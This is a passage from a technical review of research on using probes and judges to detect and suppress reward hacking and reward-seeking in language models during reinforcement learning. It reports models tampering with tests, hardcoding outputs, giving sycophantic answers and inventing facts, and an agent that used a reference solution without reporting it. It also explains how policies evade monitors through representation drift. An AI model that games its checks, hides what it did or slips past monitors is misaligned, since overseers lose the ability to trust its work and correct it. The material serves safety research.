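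The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Steering along the probe direction beat no steering by less than 2 points, so most of its 8-point lead over the random push comes from the random push lowering accuracy. At strength 2.0, the probe direction did worse than the random one. The tests used only about 100 partial solutions, and before training, one random push raised accuracy by 6 points, so gaps of this size can probably arise by chance.

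### "Gradient access"

During training, the probe supplied only one number per response, as a verifier does. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to the policy's "gradient access" to the probe, a phrase that wrongly suggests training adjusted the hidden states directly to raise the probe's output.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two cases. If a program computes a score s from the policy's own hidden states, the gradient of the average score has two terms:

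E[s ∇ log π(y|x)] + E[∇s].

The log π term makes high-scoring text more likely. The ∇s term changes the hidden states so that the same text scores higher, and it appears only if gradients flow back through the probe. The Countdown runs used only the log π term, so blocking gradients through the probe would not have prevented the collapse. Blocking them can still be worthwhile, since Fel and colleagues found that it keeps a probe more reliable as a monitor.

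In the Countdown runs, the program read the score from a separate copy of the policy and replaced that copy with the latest checkpoint each round. The hidden states could therefore still change, and this drift may have affected the scores even though no gradient directly optimized for it.

It is more useful to compare designs by how much reward a wrong answer can get from a high probe score. When the probe score is itself the reward, a wrong answer can get almost as much as a correct one.

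### Designs that limit the probe's influence

In one of Yeung and Ramaswamy's alternatives, the reward is the product

reward = verifier × probe.

A wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 earns a reward of at most 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, while a correct answer with a score of 0.5 earns 0.5. The probe still affects which correct answers the policy favors, but wrong answers can't earn a large reward. *What Broke & Why* similarly recommends giving bonuses for desirable behavior only when the answer is correct, after a run in which such bonuses kept raising the total reward while accuracy fell. Both designs depend on a sound verifier, so they can't help when there is none and the probe is meant to replace it.

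Another design uses the probe to select responses during training. The policy generates eight responses to each puzzle, and only the four with the highest probe scores are used in the update. Their rewards still come from the verifier. If a wrong answer gets into the top four alongside correct ones, its advantage is negative, so training discourages the kind of mistake that the probe overrates. The probe could still do harm by repeatedly discarding correct answers in an unusual style.

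Yeung and Ramaswamy trained both designs from the fine-tuned model and compared them with ordinary training on the verifier's reward.

| Training | First answer correct | Last answer correct | Answers per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 60.7% | 1.83 |
| Verifier × probe | 61.1% | 61.7% | 2.32 |
| Top 4 of 8 by probe score | 59.8% | – | 0.91 |

Neither design collapsed, but their gains in accuracy are uncertain. The test used 16 responses to each of 500 puzzles, and responses to the same puzzle are not independent. With one response per puzzle, the gain of 2.8 points for the product has a p-value of about 0.18, and the gain of 1.5 points for the top four is not significant either. Also, 94 of the 500 puzzles overlap with the training pool of the verifier-only model.

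The clearest change was in the number of answers per response, which the top-four design halved to an average of 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy take this as a sign that the policy learned to commit early to a correct answer. But that average means at least 9% of responses contained no answer, so part of the change may be a new kind of failure.

In theory, the safest design uses the probe only as a baseline, much as POISE does. Each response's baseline is the average probe score of the *other* responses to the same puzzle. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this design but did not compare it with ordinary training.

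### Why RLFR improved and Countdown collapsed

RLFR also trained on a probe's score, yet its policy improved. RLFR ran for 360 steps and the Countdown policies for 100, so the length of training doesn't explain the difference. The Countdown probe began with an AUROC of 0.98, so poor initial accuracy doesn't explain it either. The experiments differ in many other ways.

| | RLFR | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
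| Policy | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Hidden states for the score | Frozen original model | Copy of the policy, replaced each round |
| Probe | Attention over many tokens | Linear, one token |
| Labels | Over 600,000 graded interventions | Responses to about 400 puzzles |
| Other checks in the reward | Legibility and substance | None |
| Acceptable response when unsure | Retract the claim | None |

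No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so each is only a possible cause. The frozen model is an obvious candidate, but it protects only against representation drift, and the Countdown policies seem to have raised their scores mainly by writing misleading text. In a test by Fel and colleagues on harmful requests, where an internal score was the whole reward, reading the score from a frozen copy worked about as well as reading it from the current policy with regular refitting. Although their task was very different, this result makes the frozen model a less likely explanation.

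The type of probe may matter more. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that logistic probes on the last token, or on an average over tokens, were very sensitive to response length, and that policies easily evaded them as responses grew during training. A probe with attention was more robust. Larger and more varied training data, including well-written wrong answers and plainly written correct ones, could also help. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting correct and incorrect solutions in the same neutral prose before training the probe, but they did not try it.

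RLFR's checks on legibility and substance kept some simple tricks from increasing reward. The Countdown policies were trained without such checks, although a legibility check alone would probably have passed their tidy but wrong solutions.

The tasks may also differ in how hard real improvement is compared with exploiting the probe. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the intended behavior was easier for their policy to learn than evading the probe. An RLFR policy can withdraw a doubtful claim, but a Countdown policy has to find an equation that works. The fine-tuned Countdown model did learn to find many more such equations when the verifier rewarded it, so it was able to improve, but a familiar style was probably easier to learn than better arithmetic.

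## Monitoring a running model for reward hacking and reward-seeking

An exact verifier made it easy to see that the Countdown policies had learned to write tidy but wrong solutions. In most programming work, the only such check is the project's own tests, which a coding agent may be able to edit. A monitor can help by reading a model's hidden states while the model works and raising an alarm when they resemble those recorded during known misbehavior. As long as nobody trains the policy on the alarms, it isn't rewarded for avoiding them.

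### Wrong answers, hacks and motives

Suppose a programming task comes with a few visible tests. The table shows four things a model might do.

| Behavior | Solves the task | Reward hack | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest program with a bug | No | No | Unknown |
| Hardcodes the outputs that the visible tests expect | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Writes a working program but also deletes a test | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
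| Writes a working program, but would have hardcoded the outputs if it believed the grader preferred that | Yes | No | Yes |

*Reward-seeking* is a disposition to do whatever the model expects its grader to reward. A single response rarely reveals it, because a model may hardcode outputs simply because training reinforced doing so, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model also does honest work whenever it expects the grader to reward honest work.

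A correctness probe predicts only whether a program solves the task. Labels from hidden tests keep it from scoring hardcoded programs highly, but it still gives low scores to honest mistakes as well as hacks. Suppose 10,000 programs include 100 hacks that fail the hidden tests and 3,900 honest attempts with bugs. Even a perfect correctness probe would give all 4,000 low scores, and only 2.5% of them are hacks.

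### From token scores to an alarm

A typical monitor works in four steps:

1. A classifier scores each token of the response from its hidden state.
2. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one score for the response.
3. The program raises an alarm if this score exceeds a threshold.
4. A slower, more accurate check, by a language model or a person, examines the alarms.

The pooling rule matters because a hack may take only a few tokens. Suppose eight tokens in a 500-token response delete a test and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.064, lower than the average for an honest response whose tokens all score 0.07. Averaging only the eight highest scores gives 0.95 for the hack and 0.07 for the honest response.

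Pooling by the highest scores makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because each token is another chance to cause one. Suppose any single token above the threshold triggers an alarm, and one harmless token in 100,000 scores that high at random. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens then causes an alarm 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always does.

Engineers can set the threshold by the false positive rate, the share of honest responses that cause an alarm. If they score 1,000 honest responses, a threshold just below the 50th highest score gives a rate of 5%. Measuring recall, the share of hacks that the monitor catches, requires examples of hacks.

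The share of alarms that are real, the precision, also depends on how common hacks are. If a fraction q of all responses are hacks,

precision = q × recall / (q × recall + (1 − q) × false positive rate).

Suppose 1% of responses are hacks, recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 5%. Out of 10,000 responses, the monitor catches 70 of the 100 hacks and also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest responses. Only 70 of the 565 alarms are real, or about 12%. If the system blocked every flagged response, it would block about seven honest ones for each hack.

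If the second check in the fourth step confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, 63 real and about 25 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 72%, while overall recall falls to 63%. The second check runs on only 6% of the responses, but it helps less if both checks wrongly flag the same honest responses.

False alarms also add up over a long session. If errors are independent, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 honest responses.

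### A monitor trained on two versions of a model

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit weaknesses in how they are scored.

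They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the last four layers. They compressed the resulting features and fitted a logistic regression for each layer to predict which version of the model had produced a token. The monitor takes the unweighted average of these probabilities over all layers and tokens, and raises an alarm when it reaches 0.5.

To test the monitor on new models, the researchers fine-tuned further versions on mixtures containing 5% to 90% reward-hacking data. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hack. The table shows how well the monitor agreed with GPT-4o, measured by F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

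| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers GPT-4o labeled as hacks. If 80% of the answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.89. The perfect scores in the first row presumably mean that neither the monitor nor GPT-4o flagged any answers, a case in which F1 is normally undefined.

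The training labels are a bigger concern because they mark every token from the hacking version as a hack, even in an honest answer. The classifier may therefore partly detect traces of the fine-tuning data. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking data, but that would happen whether the monitor detects hacks or only the fine-tuning. The comparison with GPT-4o is better evidence because it concerns individual answers.

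When the models reasoned before answering, the timing of the signal differed between them. Llama's scores were high early and then fell, while Qwen's rose toward the end. Falcon's scores rose late after training on a little hacking data and were more even after training on a lot. These patterns held for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that reads only the first part of a response would therefore suit Llama better than Qwen.

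Reasoning also raised the average monitor score of some versions trained on 5% or 10% hacking data, but not of those trained on ordinary instructions. Wilhelm and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and a higher score doesn't establish that the model hacked more often.

### Labels from behavior

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled each case by what the model did rather than by which version of the model produced it. They gave Qwen3-8B up to three attempts at each programming problem, with test results between attempts. The model could edit the test file in one setting but only its solution in the other. They told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so shortcuts were common.

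The dataset contains 173,561 of these multi-turn records. GPT-5.4 labeled most of them from the final files and test results, and simple rules labeled the rest. A human auditor, with help from a language model, agreed with the labels on 97% of 305 records.

Jiang and colleagues gave each record two labels:

- *Attempt* is 1 if the final files show test tampering, hardcoded outputs, special treatment of the visible inputs or another way around the evaluation.
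- *Success* is 1 only if there was such an attempt and the program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

If the model deletes one failing test but another still fails, the record counts as an attempt but not a success. The choice of label had a large effect. The table gives several monitors' within-problem AUROC for detecting attempts when the model could edit the tests.

| Monitor | Trained on attempts | Trained on successes |
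|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, eight highest token scores | 0.981 | 0.650 |
| Hidden states, fixed averages | 0.962 | 0.303 |
| Features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.246 |
| Self-report probe | 0.990 | 0.149 |

The self-report probe reads the model's hidden state at the answer "Yes", which is supplied after the question of whether the model responded truthfully. When trained on successes, the probe usually gave attempted shortcuts lower scores than honest work. The likely reason is that when the model could edit the tests, only 294 of its 11,003 attempts counted as successes, so the probe learned from the labels to treat almost all test tampering as harmless.

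Monitors trained on successes did detect successful exploits. The two hidden-state monitors reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but only 20 test problems contained any such exploits. The gap between the two kinds of training was smaller when the test file was read-only, and it also appeared with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The best hidden-state monitor joins the hidden states of layers 18 and 24 at each token, normalizes them and computes a weighted sum. It scores the response by averaging the eight highest sums. The next table compares it with other monitors in both settings. All of them were trained on attempts except the prompted model, which had no training for the task.

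| Monitor | AUROC within problems | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge the files | 0.785 | 35.7 ms |
| 22 features of the final files | 0.985 | 1.2 ms |
| Hidden states, eight highest token scores | 0.987 | 3.2 ms |
| Self-report probe | 0.993 | 30.8 ms |
| Hidden states and file features combined | 0.997 | 8.4 ms |

The hidden states alone barely beat a simple classifier that reads the finished files. Their clearest advantages are that they improve the combined score and are available before the files are complete. The hidden-state monitor had an AUROC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the last response. Jiang and colleagues measured that point relative to the end of the response, not to the shortcut, so an alarm then may come after the model has written the shortcut.

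At a false positive rate of 1%, the combined monitor catches 99% of the shortcuts. In the test data, where 20% of the records contain a shortcut, about 96% of its alarms would be correct. If only 1% of a deployed agent's responses contained a shortcut, half of the alarms would be false at the same error rates. The error rates could also change in deployment, since a model that cheats without being encouraged to may do so less openly.

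### When a simple check is enough

A small independent experiment from 2026 found even less benefit from a probe. The experimenter trained a half-billion-parameter policy on arithmetic problems, using a grader with a planted bug that made it accept both the correct answer and the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus.

The policy never found this bug by itself. The experimenter then printed the wrong number in the prompt as a hint, added an example that copied it, and lengthened the problems to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the policy stopped calculating and copied the number every time.

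A probe on the average hidden state detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the hint caught every case, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. At the last prompt token, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, so it could barely predict the copying before the model began to answer.

The experimenter also tried to produce a hack that would be harder to see by requiring at least four lines of working, which the grader didn't check for correctness. The policy's honest accuracy rose from 78% to 91%, even though it could have invented the steps and still copied the number. The experiment used one tiny model with one run per setting, so it doesn't show that disguised hacks are rare elsewhere.

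A direct check is better than a probe if someone already knows which hack to look for, but it can miss others. Jiang and colleagues tested a classifier that used 15 features of the code's structure. Its AUROC was 0.988 when the model could edit the tests, but 0.500, or chance, when it couldn't. Adding seven features that look for copied inputs and outputs raised the second figure to 0.973. The hidden-state monitor reached 0.997 in that second setting without hand-designed features, but it had trained on labeled examples of both kinds of cheating, so these results don't show how well it would detect a completely new kind of hack.

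### Long inputs and second checks in deployment

The best-documented monitors for a widely used model are probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and Google DeepMind used the findings in deploying probes on Gemini. The findings are evidence about running a monitor at scale, but not about detecting reward hacks.

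Probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, where an attack request may appear alongside hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The table shows the share of attacks each probe missed and its false alarms on long, ordinary coding requests.

| Probe | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
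| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The *MultiMax* probe replaces averaging with a maximum. A small network first transforms each token's hidden state into a list y_j, and several scoring directions v_h then each pick out their highest-scoring token:

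score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

The harmless tokens can no longer dilute the signal, but false alarms increase, as expected from the earlier calculation. Jiang and colleagues adapted this design by averaging the eight highest scores from a single direction. Kramár and colleagues preferred a compromise that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Training on long inputs also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

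The thresholds were chosen for a setting where attacks are rare, and the error measure gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. On this measure, the window probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same inputs. The probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every input also had a lower error than Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

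Deliberate evasion remained a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests as stories, the window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Reward hacking may not involve any attempt to fool the monitor, but long inputs are likely to make it just as hard to detect, because an agent can delete one test in the middle of a very long session.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same language model, describes a similar arrangement for training records. Probes for reward hacking, dishonesty and other concerns scored every record during most of the later stages of training. A system built on Claude grouped and filtered the highest-scoring cases, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never used the probes' scores directly as a training signal.

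In one case, a coding agent found the reference solution in a project's version history, used it and didn't mention this in its report. A probe trained to detect boredom happened to flag the record. The system card gives no recall figure for the reward-hacking probe, so it is unclear how many such cases the monitors miss.

### Behavioral evidence of reward-seeking

Reward-seeking concerns what a model would do if it expected a different reward, so even detecting every hack would not measure it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

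Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that present the grader's preference as an ordinary fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models may recognize this as a test. When a prompt told one OpenAI model that the grader and users preferred different code, the model treated the contrast as a trap and wrote the code that users preferred.

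Changing only the belief about the grader gives an ambiguous result. If the documents state that the grader prefers double quotation marks, a model might infer that users prefer them too and switch in order to help the users. The method therefore uses two copies of the model:

- The first copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones.
- The second copy learns the reverse.

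If the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader over the users. Højmark and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two copies' rates of using double quotation marks. They validated the method on models deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

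They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose during the run. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

A clearer example came from an honesty test in which the model could complete its task only by breaking its promise to be honest. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other said the reverse.

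| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model loyal to the leadership would show the opposite pattern, keeping its promise when the leadership valued honesty. The late version instead acted on its prediction of what the grader would reward.

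Training on reward hacking also increased reward-seeking. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Reward hacking and reward-seeking are different, but learning one may encourage the other.

The results apply to the tasks tested and to versions without safety training, so they don't show how strongly the released o3 seeks reward. The invented documents may differ in ways that favor the grader, despite efforts to match them. The test requires fine-tuning two copies of a model, so it can't monitor individual responses as a probe can.

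### Looking for reward-seeking in hidden states

No published probe appears to measure reward-seeking from hidden states. The closest evidence concerns *grader awareness*, which means that the model internally represents that something will grade its work. But a model can be aware of a grader and still do what its user wants.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.8 reports a search for such awareness in tens of thousands of training episodes. A second network translated the hidden state at each of 50 random tokens per episode into a short description. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description was about a grader.

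About 5% of the episodes showed signs of grader awareness that neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading, the model seemed to adapt its behavior to exploit the grader. Anthropic doesn't treat these figures as precise estimates, because the translating network can invent content and 50 tokens are a small sample of a long episode.

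The later study of Mythos 5 adds a causal test. Anthropic first found that grader awareness grew during training and was concentrated in coding tasks that a language model graded in ways that were easier to exploit. Anthropic also computed simple directions in the hidden states by contrasting prompts with and without a grader, and the results supported these findings. An attempt to detect grader awareness with sparse autoencoders failed.

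Researchers then pushed the hidden states away from grader awareness while the model worked. The model became less likely to praise its own conduct, to announce that it had followed instructions or to present minor decisions as judgment calls. Its reward for behavior also fell. The content of its solutions seemed mostly unchanged, although Anthropic didn't measure this.

So a representation of the grader affected what the model wrote, mainly its style of presentation. This influence is one part of reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it. The experiment didn't test whether the model would try to satisfy the grader when doing so conflicted with what its user or developer wanted. Anthropic ran these analyses on a version that differed from the final Mythos 5. It found little grader awareness in records of the model's ordinary use inside the company.

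The contrastive method could provide labels for a more direct probe. Researchers could measure reward-seeking in many saved versions of several models, train a probe on some of these versions, and test whether it predicts the measured gap in the others. The test would need models from separate training runs, because within a single run a probe could succeed just by recognizing how long a model had trained.

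## Penalizing or discarding what a probe flags during training

If a monitor flags reward hacks during training, engineers can use those flags to keep the training from reinforcing the hacks. They can subtract a penalty from the reward of every flagged rollout, or they can use *screening*, which drops flagged rollouts from the update. In both cases the flags affect what the policy learns, so the policy may learn to avoid being flagged while still hacking.

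### Effects on a single update

Suppose a program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and GRPO samples four programs for one problem. One is correct, two are wrong, and the fourth, which the monitor flags, passes only by tampering with the tests. The table shows each program's advantage (its reward minus the group's average).

| Program | Reward | No monitor | Penalty of 3 | Screening |
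|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Hack, flagged | 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 | No update |

The penalty pushes the policy away from a flagged hack as strongly as from a wrong answer, while screening doesn't push it either way. False alarms do more damage with a penalty, because it teaches the policy to avoid a good answer that screening would only discard. Neither helps when the monitor misses a hack, because the hack then gets the same advantage as a correct program.

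A penalty can discourage hacking only if honest attempts earn more on average. Let s be the chance that an honest attempt passes, r the monitor's recall, f its false positive rate, and c the size of the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing. Measured in units of that reward, and ignoring the points for compiling, the average rewards are

honest attempt: s − c × f

hack: 1 − c × r.

Honest attempts therefore earn more if

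s > 1 − c(r − f).

If the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, honest attempts have to succeed more than 20% of the time with a full-size penalty (c = 1) and more than 60% of the time with a half-size penalty. The comparison is rough because the monitor's error rates, treated here as fixed, can change as the policy learns.

### Three tasks that invite hacking

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda tested both interventions on Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026). The study covers 670 training runs, with ten random seeds for each setup. The seeds differ in the order of the training data. The policy answered without reasoning first, and nobody prompted or fine-tuned it to cheat.

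| Environment | Task | Flaw in the reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve LeetCode programming problems | A program can replace the function that runs the tests | Tampering with the tests |
| Medical chat | Answer a patient who suggests a right or wrong diagnosis | Half credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion | Sycophancy |
| Biographies | Write a paragraph about a famous person | Amount of detail counts double | Inventing facts |

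Most of the experiments use the coding environment. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacked if hacks come to outnumber correct programs, or if the policy's accuracy falls below half its original level. Without a monitor, every run on the standard set of problems was hacked.

Their basic probe reads the current policy's hidden states and, like the MultiMax probe for Gemini, uses attention and a maximum over scores. It is *out-of-domain* because its training data contains deception and sycophancy but none of the coding hacks. The basic judge is Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that reads the response along with a general description of reward hacking. The penalty for each flagged response equaled the reward for a passing program.

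With either monitor, the policy still hacked in most runs. Policies trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than policies trained in an environment without the flaw.

The probe's error rates partly explain this failure. On held-out coding responses, it caught 51% of the hacks and flagged 9.6% of the other responses. By the formula above, honest attempts would have needed a 59% success rate to earn more reward than hacks, but they succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began rising sharply. Hacking therefore probably received more reward even before the policy adapted to the probe. The judge caught 67% of the hacks and flagged 3.5% of the other responses, which lowers the required success rate to about 36%.

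### Random errors and learnable errors

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, to separate a monitor's accuracy from its other properties. Because the errors are random, the policy can't lower its chance of an alarm by changing how it writes a hack.

At 90% accuracy, such a monitor leaves hacks with an average reward of 0.8 points and honest attempts with about 1.25, assuming a 35% success rate. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacks at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, and the policies trained with them could solve at least as many problems.

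Monitors with the same accuracy don't necessarily deter hacking equally well, since the real monitors missed many hacks but raised few false alarms. The judge was 86% accurate on held-out responses, and its recall minus its false positive rate was 0.64. A simulated monitor with the same accuracy would have a difference of 0.72, so it would deter hacking better from the start. But the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy has a difference of only 0.40, and it still did at least as well as the judge. This suggests that the advantage of random errors is real and not just an effect of how the comparison defines accuracy.

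Accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which real monitor would work best. The language models GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B judged the held-out responses about equally well, scoring 85.2% and 85.7%, but policies trained with GLM as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though the comparison included only four judges. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

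### Representation drift

A probe can start to miss hacks because the policy writes them differently or because the policy's hidden states have changed. To isolate the change in hidden states, Wong and colleagues run the same text through the trained model and the original one, and apply the same probe to both:

representation drift = score on the trained model − score on the original model.

Suppose a hack scores 0.80 on the original model and 0.45 on the trained one, a drift of −0.35. At the basic coding probe's threshold of 0.48, the hack no longer triggers an alarm, even though its text is unchanged.

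The researchers also built an *in-domain* probe from hacks the policy had produced in the first three unmonitored runs. They then used this probe as a penalty in new runs with the three original seeds and seven others.

| Probe used for the penalty | Hacking | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain | In most runs | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| In-domain, new seeds | Suppressed | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
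| In-domain, same seeds | Suppressed | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The in-domain probe prevented hacking, but its scores drifted on new seeds at least as much as the out-of-domain probe's did. Its scores stayed stable only when its training data came from a run with the same data order. Getting that data would require completing a run that hacks, then repeating the run with the probe. The comparison also favors the in-domain probe because these runs used somewhat easier problems, some of which had appeared in the probe's training data.

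In the runs with an out-of-domain probe, hacks that the probe would also have missed on the original model consistently became common before the drift occurred. The drift was concentrated in layer 22, which the probe read. Probes trained on the same data found a smaller drift in layer 18, none in layer 9, and a slight increase in scores in two later layers. The drift's location makes it unlikely that it was just a general side effect of training.

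The penalty was a single number per response, and no gradient passed through the probe. Wong and colleagues note that their result contradicts an earlier 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which ordinary reward penalties did not cause this kind of drift. Blocking gradients removes the direct pressure on the hidden states, but they can still change along with the text.

One run shows why it matters to measure drift directly. Its probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of the responses. The policy never hacked, so every alarm was false. By step 400 the alarms had almost stopped and the average drift was about −0.2. On a fixed set of hacks from other runs, the probe's recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. Anyone watching only the policy's answers would have missed this decline and seen a complete success. Measuring drift during training takes only a saved copy of the original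 model and an occasional extra pass over the same text.

### The size of the penalty

Wong and colleagues measured how much the monitor contributed to the reward by dividing the average size of the penalty by the average of the other rewards during the first 20 steps. They varied this ratio by changing the penalty's weight and the probe's threshold. They also compared a fixed penalty for flagged responses with one proportional to the score.

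Stronger signals suppressed hacking better. Across setups, the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the share of runs that hacked or collapsed. Penalties with a low weight or few alarms failed completely, and the policy kept hacking despite the occasional penalty. The formula explains why, since with a penalty half as large as the reward, honest work earns more reward than hacking only if it succeeds more than half the time, even with a perfect monitor.

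A larger ratio also went with more drift, but the correlation was only −0.24, so other differences between the runs mattered much more. The clearest damage came from a proportional penalty with twice the weight of the reward, where 40% of the runs collapsed. A proportional penalty lowers the reward for nearly every response, and at this weight the average penalty was almost as large as the reward for a correct program. In the collapsed runs, the policy wrote useless answers that the probe scored low instead of attempting the problems. Drift in these runs averaged −0.62.

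Easier problems help even without a stronger penalty because they raise s, the success rate of honest attempts. The original model solved 20% of the standard training problems and 49% of an easier set of the same size. On the easier set, only 60% of the unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training barely changed the results, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacks.

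### Why screening stopped the drift but not the hacks

Screening with probes eliminated representation drift, probably because it stops flagged programs from being compared with unflagged ones. Suppose two correct programs earn the same reward and the probe flags one by mistake. A penalty gives the flagged program a much lower advantage, so the policy learns to write programs with lower probe scores. Screening removes the flagged program, and the other program's advantage depends only on its reward.

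Screening is weaker against the hacks themselves. Discarding the hacks that the probe catches produces no update that makes hacking less likely, and the hacks it misses still earn full reward. Even a few misses therefore reinforce hacking on net, and the kinds of hacks that the probe misses can spread. A large enough penalty can reverse this effect.

Even when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every hack, four of ten runs still hacked. They counted a response as a hack only if it tampered with the tests and failed to solve the problem. Responses that tampered with the tests but also solved the problem therefore passed the screen, and training reinforced the tampering along with the solution. The policy learned to tamper routinely and then did so on problems it couldn't solve.

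The researchers recommend screening with a low threshold, so that it also removes responses that merely resemble hacks. But a low threshold leaves fewer rollouts to learn from, so any hack the screen misses has more influence on the update. Judges did not benefit from screening.

A December 2025 pilot study by the same researchers made penalties look better. It used a probe trained on hacks from similar coding tasks. None of the three runs with the penalty hacked, while one of the three with screening did. The larger study also found that a penalty from an in-domain probe suppresses hacking, but its drift measurements show that the probe may become less reliable in the process.

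### Sycophancy and invented facts

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds, replaced the hardest prompts with easier ones, used the probes for screening instead of penalties, and used more capable judges. The table compares the basic and improved monitors with unmonitored training.

| Environment | Monitor | Basic version | Improved version, change in hacking rate |
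|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a policy trained without the flaw. The probe did so despite an AUROC of only 0.65 on held-out responses. At its lower threshold, it flagged 75% of the sycophantic answers and 48% of the others. Screening discarded the flagged answers rather than penalizing them, and accuracy on ordinary patient questions fell by just 1.2 points. A penalty with so many false alarms might well have done serious damage.

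The biography probe failed mainly because its training data came from a general collection of hallucinations. It caught 68% of the hacks in its test set but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The average share of correct claims shows how little it helped:

| Policy | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23% |
| Trained without the flaw | 49% |
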